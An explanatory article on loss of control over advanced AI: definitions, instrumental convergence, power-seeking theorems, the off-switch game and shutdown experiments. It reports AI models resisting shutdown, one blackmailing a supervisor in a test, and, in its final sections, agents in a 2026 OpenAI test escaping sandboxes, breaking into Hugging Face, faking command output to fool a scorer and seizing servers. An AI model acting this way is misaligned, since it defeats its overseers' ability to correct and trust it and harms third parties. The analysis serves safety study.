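# Loss of control over advanced AI: whether it could lead to catastrophe, and how humans might regain control

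## What loss of control means and how its degrees differ

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised the concern long before today's AI systems existed, and Turing referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) when he did so (*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026).

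California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that AI developers must report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk. But Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing definitions and found no agreement on what the term covers. Definitions range from the broadest, which according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026) technically includes a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails, to the narrowest, which includes only the end of humanity. AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026, and whether that counts as loss of control depends on the definition used.

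### Basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by using tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or browsing the web. A chatbot that suggests which parts to order leaves the ordering to a person, whereas an agent places the order itself. An agent can also start another agent and delegate part of the job to it.

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds to an input. They can be stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Switching off one machine therefore stops the instance running there but does not affect other copies.

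Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Rogue AI" here means a system that is out of control and works against attempts to restore control. Neither term implies consciousness or ill will.

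Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it, change it or switch it off. It matters most when something else has gone wrong, because engineers can repair a misaligned system if it accepts correction, but cannot easily try again if it resists.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment, for instance one without internet access, that keeps a program from affecting anything outside it. Developers test agents in sandboxes for this reason.

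### Difficult recovery as part of the definition

The 2026 definition sets two strict conditions. The first is that nobody controls the system. An agent that ignores its user does not meet this condition if the company that hosts it can still cut it off. If thieves copy a model's weights and direct the copy to their own ends, the condition is not met either, because the thieves control the copy.

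The second condition in Bengio and colleagues' definition is that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Regaining control means restoring people's ability to direct, limit and stop the systems, and confirming that they have it back. Because the definition includes cases where recovery is extremely costly but possible, the term alone doesn't imply that a loss of control would be permanent. Whether recovery is possible depends on how many copies of the systems exist, who can reach them, and what the systems can do to stop people from trying to regain control.

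Counting past cases would not answer that question either, because the definition excludes easy recoveries, such as an escape that engineers end in an afternoon. A list of losses of control in this sense would contain only hard cases, whatever the odds of recovery were when each one began.

The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that remains in the 2026 edition's glossary. Whether a path is clear depends on what people can see at the time, but the cost and possibility of recovery do not. Stix and colleagues observed that the older phrase left open whether a case would count as loss of control if recovery was very difficult but achievable; under the 2026 phrase, it does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its emergency response framework on the distinction between extremely costly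 and impossible recovery. Planners have reason to want this distinction, because money and effort could still help in an extremely costly case. But during an emergency, responders may not know which case they are in, and if they assume recovery is impossible, they have no reason to try.

The European code of practice defines loss of control as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct ...", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). This definition has no condition about recovery, and the word "reliably" makes it broad. Stix and colleagues point to a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers this case, but the definition in the international reports does not, because people regained control easily.

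Bengio and colleagues also confine their chapter to active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. This can happen without any system resisting human control. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, is a form of passive loss of control.

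### Severity and persistence

The phrase "loss of control" can cover everything from a wiped database to extinction, so one remedy is to grade it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered warning levels. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, based their grades on other researchers' scenarios. They read 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its monetary cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The rest involve engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure, war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation.

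Each scenario gets a position on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, and it has two parts: keeping the AI system from doing more, and halting the process that it has already set off. (If an agent has opened the gates of a dam, switching the agent off does not stop the water.)

Stix and colleagues derive three degrees of loss of control from the resulting plot. Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers great damage or suffering that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control covers maximally severe, permanent events, with human extinction as the standard example. Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues based this figure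 on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. Bounded loss of control becomes strict at existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They found no accepted figure for that threshold and drew the line for illustration.

The degrees are useful vocabulary but much weaker as measurements. Apollo Research's accompanying summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), calls them approximate and warns that mixing them up invites overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for serious ones. Stix and colleagues use one estimate of economic damage to score both severity and persistence, arguing that longer events cost more, though they acknowledge that the proxy is imperfect. All 12 scenarios therefore get the same score on both axes and lie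 on a diagonal. The plot has no place for a system that nobody can remove but that does little damage, or for a brief disaster that ends by itself. The least costly scenario comes to about $30 billion, so none falls under deviation, the only degree with everyday examples. The study also leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain to price, so the plot has no place for a future in which people survive without any say in it.

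These degrees match the 2026 definition only roughly, with bounded loss of control as the "extremely costly" branch and strict as the "impossible" one. A situation can be impossible to reverse without being maximally severe. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that an irreversible loss of control of some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic".

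### What being in control requires

All these definitions describe what is missing without defining control itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. The reliability requirement excludes winning the lottery, and the last condition excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

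One definition of control uses a function f(g, s), which returns yes if the goal g is plausible and the means s can reliably attain it, and no otherwise. A person or organisation is in control if it only chooses pairs of goals and means for which the function returns yes. It is in control of a particular goal g if at least one means s available to it makes f(g, s) yes. It can therefore be in control of a large goal but not of a smaller one that serves it, or the other way round.

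Chin and colleagues name four requirements. The first is the ability to set and reset goals, including giving up a goal that has become unattainable. The second is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which each round of sensing also detects the effects of the last intervention.

The third requirement is enough variety of response. The idea comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who argued in 1956 that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. A heater that copes with mild weather but fails in a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues count only what a system will do in practice, not everything it can do, so a shutdown switch that company policy forbids anyone to use doesn't count as one of an operator's responses.

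The fourth requirement is that the parts pursue goals that fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company sets routes and bonuses but leaves the driving to its drivers, and it is in control as long as their own aims lead them to deliver parcels on time. Chin and colleagues see a trade-off in how much freedom the drivers have. Drivers with more freedom can handle more surprises, but they can also diverge further from what the company wants, and rules that prevent this also limit what they can do. The same trade-off applies to AI agents, which are useful largely because they act without detailed instructions.

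By this standard nobody has absolute control, and people have been losing some control for as long as they have had goals. Chin and colleagues accept this and say that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses. Their account is so broad that a missed sales target could count as a loss of control, which makes it a poor test for declaring an emergency. It is better suited to finding which part of an arrangement has failed.

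### One stop order under each definition

In a hypothetical case, a grocery wholesaler uses a logistics agent to keep its warehouses stocked, and that agent has delegated purchasing to a second agent with its own login to the suppliers' ordering systems. When the operator orders the logistics agent to stop, it stops, but the order never reaches the second agent, which keeps spending $40,000 an hour.

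This is already a loss of control under the European wording, because the operator could not reliably shut the system down. It is not one under the 2026 definition, because the wholesaler can cancel the login, the suppliers can refuse the orders and the bank can block the payments, all at little cost. It counts as a deviation on Apollo Research's scale, and a tiny one, since at that rate the agent would need about four years to reach $1.4 billion.

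On Chin and colleagues' account, the operator has lost control of one goal, "buy nothing after noon", but the company as a whole remains in control because it is still solvent and still delivering. The four requirements help to locate the fault. The operator could still set a new goal. But the intervention reached only one of the two agents, and if the screen showed only the first agent's activity, sensing failed as well. Variety was too small, since the operator had a single response and the situation needed a different one. Alignment also failed, although nothing inside the second agent changed, because the company wanted full shelves only until noon.

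Suppose the second agent has copied its weights to rented servers in several countries and opens new accounts as fast as the suppliers close the old ones. If removing every copy would be extremely costly, the 2026 definition applies, though Bengio and colleagues do not specify what counts as extreme. The case could still be a "deviation" on Apollo Research's scale, because the plot measures only monetary cost, which may stay below $1.4 billion even though the copies are very hard to remove.

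The verdicts can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose both agents obey the stop order, but the wholesaler dismissed its human planners two years ago and nobody left can run the warehouses. No AI system is out of anyone's control, so neither the European wording nor the 2026 definition applies. Chin and colleagues would still call this a loss of control, because the company can no longer reach its goals. They list staff cuts of this kind among the ways AI use reduces an organisation's variety. The company will probably switch the agents back on because it can't operate without them, which makes the stop button less useful.

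Finally, imagine copies of an AI system that nobody can delete but that buy nothing and don't interfere with anything people want. The 2026 definition counts this as a loss of control of the "impossible" kind. Chin and colleagues would not count it as a loss, because they do not require people to control AI systems as long as people can still set and reach their own goals.

### From one system to humanity's future

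Much of the disagreement arises because people don't specify what is out of control. It may be one system, such as the purchasing agent, or all of an organisation's systems, if managers can no longer tell which agents are running or with whose permissions. It may also be humanity's future, if people everywhere can no longer change the course of events that matter to them. Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish between individuals, coordinated groups and humanity, and stress that a loss of control at one level need not lead to a loss at a higher level. They add that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems could lead to losing influence over the world, without explaining how.

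An incident at one company is evidence of a risk to humanity only if loss of control could spread from one system to an organisation, and from there to the world. It might spread from one system to an organisation through shared logins, or through shared weights, since every copy of a model has the same flaws. Spreading from an organisation to the world is harder. The systems would have to move beyond the organisation or already run things that others depend on, and they would have to withstand governments, hosting companies and rivals that want to stop them.

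"Catastrophe" has two meanings in this debate: death or destruction on a very large scale, and the lasting loss of humanity's say over its future. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts take seriously an outcome of each kind, the extinction of humanity and its marginalisation. Either kind of catastrophe can happen without the other. A pandemic that an AI system helped to start could kill millions and leave the survivors fully in charge, and people could live in comfort under arrangements they have no power to change. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe, but lists the complete marginalisation of humanity as a possible result. If that marginalisation were lasting, it would be a catastrophe in the second sense.

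Arguments about AI use different senses of catastrophe. A prediction that an out-of-control system would kill most people concerns the first sense, mass death, and evidence of slow dependence on AI does little to support it. Gradual disempowerment is a catastrophe in the second sense, the permanent loss of humanity's say over decisions, even if nobody dies. The claim that every outside measure against an out-of-control system would fail is about control, and it implies a catastrophe of either kind only if the system would also do great harm or permanently take decisions out of human hands. Critics who object to shutting down the internet or the power grid in an emergency apply the first sense to the remedy, since a shutdown could also kill people. Proposals to merge human minds with AI are meant to preserve humanity's say, so the second sense is the right test for them. A merger would fail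 that test if the AI made the decisions, even if everyone stayed alive and healthy.

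## Why an AI system might resist correction

An AI system can keep running after a stop order because the order never reached it, as in the case of the wholesaler's purchasing agent. Engineers can repair such a fault. Recovery is harder if a system receives the order and works to prevent people from carrying it out, and much of the fear of losing control is about such systems. Nobody would have to design this resistance deliberately. According to an argument that dates back to 2008, it could arise from almost any goal.

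### The argument from instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He described several "drives", or tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless designers explicitly counteract them. These included protecting their goals from modification, protecting themselves from harm, and acquiring resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

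The argument depends on four premises. The first is that the system has a goal, meaning only that it chooses actions by how much they promote some outcome. The system need not feel anything or have a will to live.

The second premise is that a system can reach most goals more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources. A purchasing agent meant to keep shelves full cannot fill them while it is off. If its operator changes the goal to saving money, the shelves will probably be emptier. With a larger budget, the agent could fill more of them.

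The third premise is that the system can work this out and will act on it. The fourth is that correction threatens all of these advantages, since a shutdown ends the run, retraining can change the goal, and cancelling logins takes away resources. If all four premises hold, the system has a reason to resist correction whatever its goal is, although something else it values can outweigh that reason.

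The second premise has exceptions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would only delay the delivery. Researchers also disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it does not, whereas Gallow finds that rational agents do lean towards keeping their desires.

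Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Bostrom's thesis infers that agents are likely to pursue something from the claim that it would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow similarly says that a billion dollars would be useful to him, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An AI system could likewise benefit from staying on and still accept a shutdown, if resisting would mean giving up something it values more or if it also values obeying people. The argument therefore identifies a pressure towards resistance but does not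 establish how strong it is.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to replace this intuition with proofs. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent chooses an action at each step to move between states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest expected total reward.

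Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for state s itself, because the agent cannot change where it already is. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state with no way out, such as "switched off", has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can choose between staying where it is and moving to one other state for good, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

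Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have more power for most reward functions, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. In both results, "most" means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the choice with more options as favour the alternative. The proofs also require a symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one under different labels.

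For example, suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of three states, "off", room A or room B, and the rewards for them are 3, 1 and 0 in some order. "Off" has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms has it in the other four. With 99 rooms, "off" would come first in only 1% of the orders. Turner and colleagues use similar reasoning to conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown when agents maximise average reward over the long run. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour staying alive even though few resemble the game's own score.

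The result covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to generalise, but they only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They said they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

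Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later removed one of these assumptions, optimality, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They extend the results from optimal policies to a wide range of "retargetable" procedures, which can be pointed at different outcomes by changing a parameter. These include every decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. So it is not enough to object that real systems are not optimal. The results still rely on counting shuffled goals, however, and most of the critics' objections are to this counting.

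### From theorems to trained systems

Developers do not choose reward functions at random, so the share of reward functions that favor power-seeking is not the probability that a real system will seek power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad supports this point with an example about himself. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but that does not mean he narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would create many more ways to reassign the numbers so that they favour crime, yet his behaviour would stay the same. Similarly, if a system learned its values from reasonably good training and accepts shutdown,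 that is not merely luck.

His "Dreamland" example raises another objection to the counting. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as practically the same as being off. But then the number of states would no longer predict what the agent will do, and the theorem would no longer support the original conclusion about shutdown.

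Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He represents a desire as a function that assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, and asks whether a rational system would choose a given act from n options with a probability above 1/n. Any probability above 1/n counts as a bias, however small the difference. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the system's desires or give it more choices later, but none towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

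Gallow models shutdown differently from Turner and colleagues, which may explain why his result seems to contradict the shutdown theorem. In their model, "off" is typically one state with one reward. Gallow's system can have desires about everything that happens in the world, including events after its own shutdown. His finding that agents lean towards having more choices later agrees with part of what Turner and colleagues proved, although he warns that having more choices is not the same as surviving or gaining power.

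Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring training into the theory in 2023. Their main assumption, as Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour on the states it visited in training. Nothing then constrains the rewards it assigns to new states. If the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, every reward function that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation has a counterpart, with two rewards swapped, that favours carrying on. If the situation offers many ways to carry on, only a small minority of reward functions favour shutdown.

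Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the reward functions are equally likely, because current systems do carry lessons over to new cases. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because none appeared in its training. This is a strong objection, but it does not show that systems will carry over the right lesson about shutdown. The agent that went to the coin's old position had also carried over a lesson, but the wrong one. Thorstad replies that known failures of this kind are far from catastrophic and often involve very simple systems.

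He also relies on language models' answers to moral questions. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows it could recognise the moral problem when asked about it directly, but is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a long task, when nobody has pointed the problem out.

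In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may predict little, because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, evidence from weak systems may understate the problem for very powerful ones.

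Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different conclusions. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, a step in Joe Carlsmith's well-known argument for existential risk. Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, requires less. A system could cause it by resisting shutdown for some ordinary reason, if it was capable enough to make recovery extremely costly. Thorstad does not expect sceptics to deny that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene substantially. His objections therefore count more against predicting catastrophe than against preparing for systems that resist shutdown.

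### The off-switch game

Asking an AI system to stop may itself change what the system does. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something off the ground than leave it there, but drops it when told to. A request can matter to an AI system because the system cares about people's wishes, or because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful.

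Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the value of such evidence into a mathematical model. A robot is considering an action that has value U for a human. The robot does not know U exactly, but it has beliefs about how likely the different values are. It has three options:

- It can bypass the off switch and act, which is worth the expected value E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
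- It can defer, which means announcing the plan and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

A human who never errs allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0, so even a robot that is almost sure its plan is good loses nothing by waiting. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is worth strictly more than either, because the human will stop the action when U is negative and allow it otherwise.

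The result assumes that the robot's goal is to maximise value for the human. A misaligned system with a different goal doesn't have this reason to defer, because the human's veto gives it no information about what it is pursuing. The result also assumes that the human's choice depends on U. If the switch went off at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

People make mistakes, so suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the first example, U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot defers, the human allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. In the second example, the chance of +10 rises to 0.95. Acting is then worth 8.5, and deferring is worth 9.5(1 − e) − e = 9.5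 − 10.5e.

| Robot's belief | Act | Switch off | Defer, e = 0 | Defer, e = 0.1 | Defer, e = 0.3 | Defer, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, otherwise −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.8 | −1 |
| 95% chance of +10, otherwise −20 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 6.35 | 4.25 |

The uncertain robot defers as long as the human's error rate, e, is below about 0.43. Above that, it does better to switch itself off, and it never has a reason to bypass the human. The confident robot defers only if e is below about 0.095. If the human is wrong one time in ten, the uncertain robot waits for permission and the confident one bypasses the switch. For a robot that is 99% confident, the limit falls to about 0.02.

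If the confident robot's beliefs are accurate, the human is slightly better off when it goes ahead. The robot isn't malfunctioning or pursuing a goal of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The danger is misplaced confidence. Suppose the robot believes the chance of success is 0.95 and the true figure is 0.6. By bypassing the switch, it removes the human veto that would have guarded against this error, and the average result is −2. Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time would have produced an average of 4.6.

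Confidence matters less if the possible loss is large enough. If the bad outcome is −1,000 instead of −20 and the chance of success stays at 0.95, acting is worth −40.5, so the robot either defers or, if e is above about 0.16, switches itself off. This supports Thorstad's suggestion that an urgent request to stop could persuade a system that cares about people, because the request should make the system think disaster is more likely. The request would work only if the system gives enough weight to the chance that it is wrong.

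A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human who rarely errs when the stakes are high, and they find the same conflict between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what humans value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in their model can learn how much the human values its action only from the human's decision about whether to switch it off. If it could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide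 for itself.

Another approach is to train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes, did this in small grid games. In one game, the agent has two steps to collect coins before shutdown, and can press a button that postpones shutdown by three steps. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects every coin. An agent trained to have no preference chooses at random between the short run and the long one, so it collects fewer coins on average. Thorstad points out that this loss grows without limit as the extra steps become more valuable, and argues that developers should know how serious shutdown resistance is before they accept that loss.

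### Experiments on shutdown

Direct evidence of resistance comes from tests in which a model learns that it will be shut down. Thorstad describes one that Anthropic reported in 2025. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether 13 leading models would resist being shut down, in what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment so far. They gave each model a series of maths problems, which it had to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok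 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

These rates are less surprising given that the models had instructions to finish a task and no indication that the shutdown served any purpose. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instructions said that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when they said that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

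Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether the remaining resistance came from ambiguity. A model could think it had to both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, without being told how to allow it. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, by requesting the next problem, resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would wipe the model so that a more capable system could replace it.

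The second result is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. A system that valued its survival should have resisted more after learning that it faced deletion, unless it was hiding its aims. The experiments fit better with models that were trying to finish an assigned task and put that task first when instructions conflicted. That explanation is still compatible with instrumental convergence, since a model has to keep running to finish the task whether or not it values survival. It suggests that the motive was weak enough for a clear instruction to override.

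Thorstad adds that the experiment involved only one task, that carrying on would have caused no harm, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The last point is true only of the runs that included an explicit instruction to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models each resisted in most runs. These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the percentages can't be applied directly to the systems of late 2026.

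Clear wording is a practical remedy when researchers have time to revise a prompt and rerun the test. In an emergency, an operator may have to stop an agent without knowing which of its instructions, written by someone else, conflict with the stop order. The resistance rates from before the prompt was clarified are relevant to that situation, as well as the zero rates from afterward.

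## What happened when AI agents exceeded their limits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers set up the shutdown experiments to see what models would do, but in 2025 and 2026 agents also exceeded their limits when nobody had planned for it. Hindustan Times traces such cases back to December 2025, when researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside computers. The most serious case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

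### The test behind the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called the "flag". According to the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and the company had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

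*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts provided by OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had six days at OpenAI, and the company set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details from the report. Because the transcripts were so long, AI agents did much of the reading, so the counts below are approximate. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

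About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Many had tasks that nobody could solve. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents later discussed with each other.

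The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal server and could see traces of each other there. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on the server. Others found it and replied, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting on this improvised message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

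Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report gives a similar account. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive was instead to fool a scoring program. The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a program would check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they held the flags back and looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mostly for clues about how the program worked. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

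In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack anyway, typically reasoning that it would help the group. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would be useful to others. An agent concerned above all with its own survival or score would not have done this. The behaviour fits a weaker form of instrumental convergence, because the agents sought access, information and allies, all of which are useful for finishing a task.

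The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had faked a command's output. These were small tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But the faked output was in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, so both accounts can be true only if the monitors read a different record.

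### Who noticed, and when

The dates come from OpenAI's report and, for the moment when Hugging Face cut off access, from Wijk and colleagues. Times are in UTC.

- 26 May: Agents in a training run used the software server to get onto the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.
- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that they did not need to stop it.
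- 5 July: The agents' traffic had crashed the server, and responders discovered that agents had administrator rights on it. They took it offline and had a rebuilt one running the next day.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production workers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories.
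- 13 July: Hugging Face cut off their access. It disclosed the breach three days later.
- 19 July: At 12:03 a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own servers. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37.
- 20 July: OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

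Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the unknown attacker had affected any of its data.

By then the attack had been over for a week. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it has since introduced, which checks models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team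 more than a day before the breach.

### Russell's claim about OpenAI's infrastructure

In November 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure. Hindustan Times quoted him as saying that the agents that broke into Hugging Face came back and "took control of a large part of OpenAI as well".

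OpenAI's report confirms a serious compromise. On 19 July agents broke out of their container and got full control of the machine it ran on. Agents also gained administrator rights over a cluster of servers in the research environment and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They opened connections that may have exposed part of the environment to the internet. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

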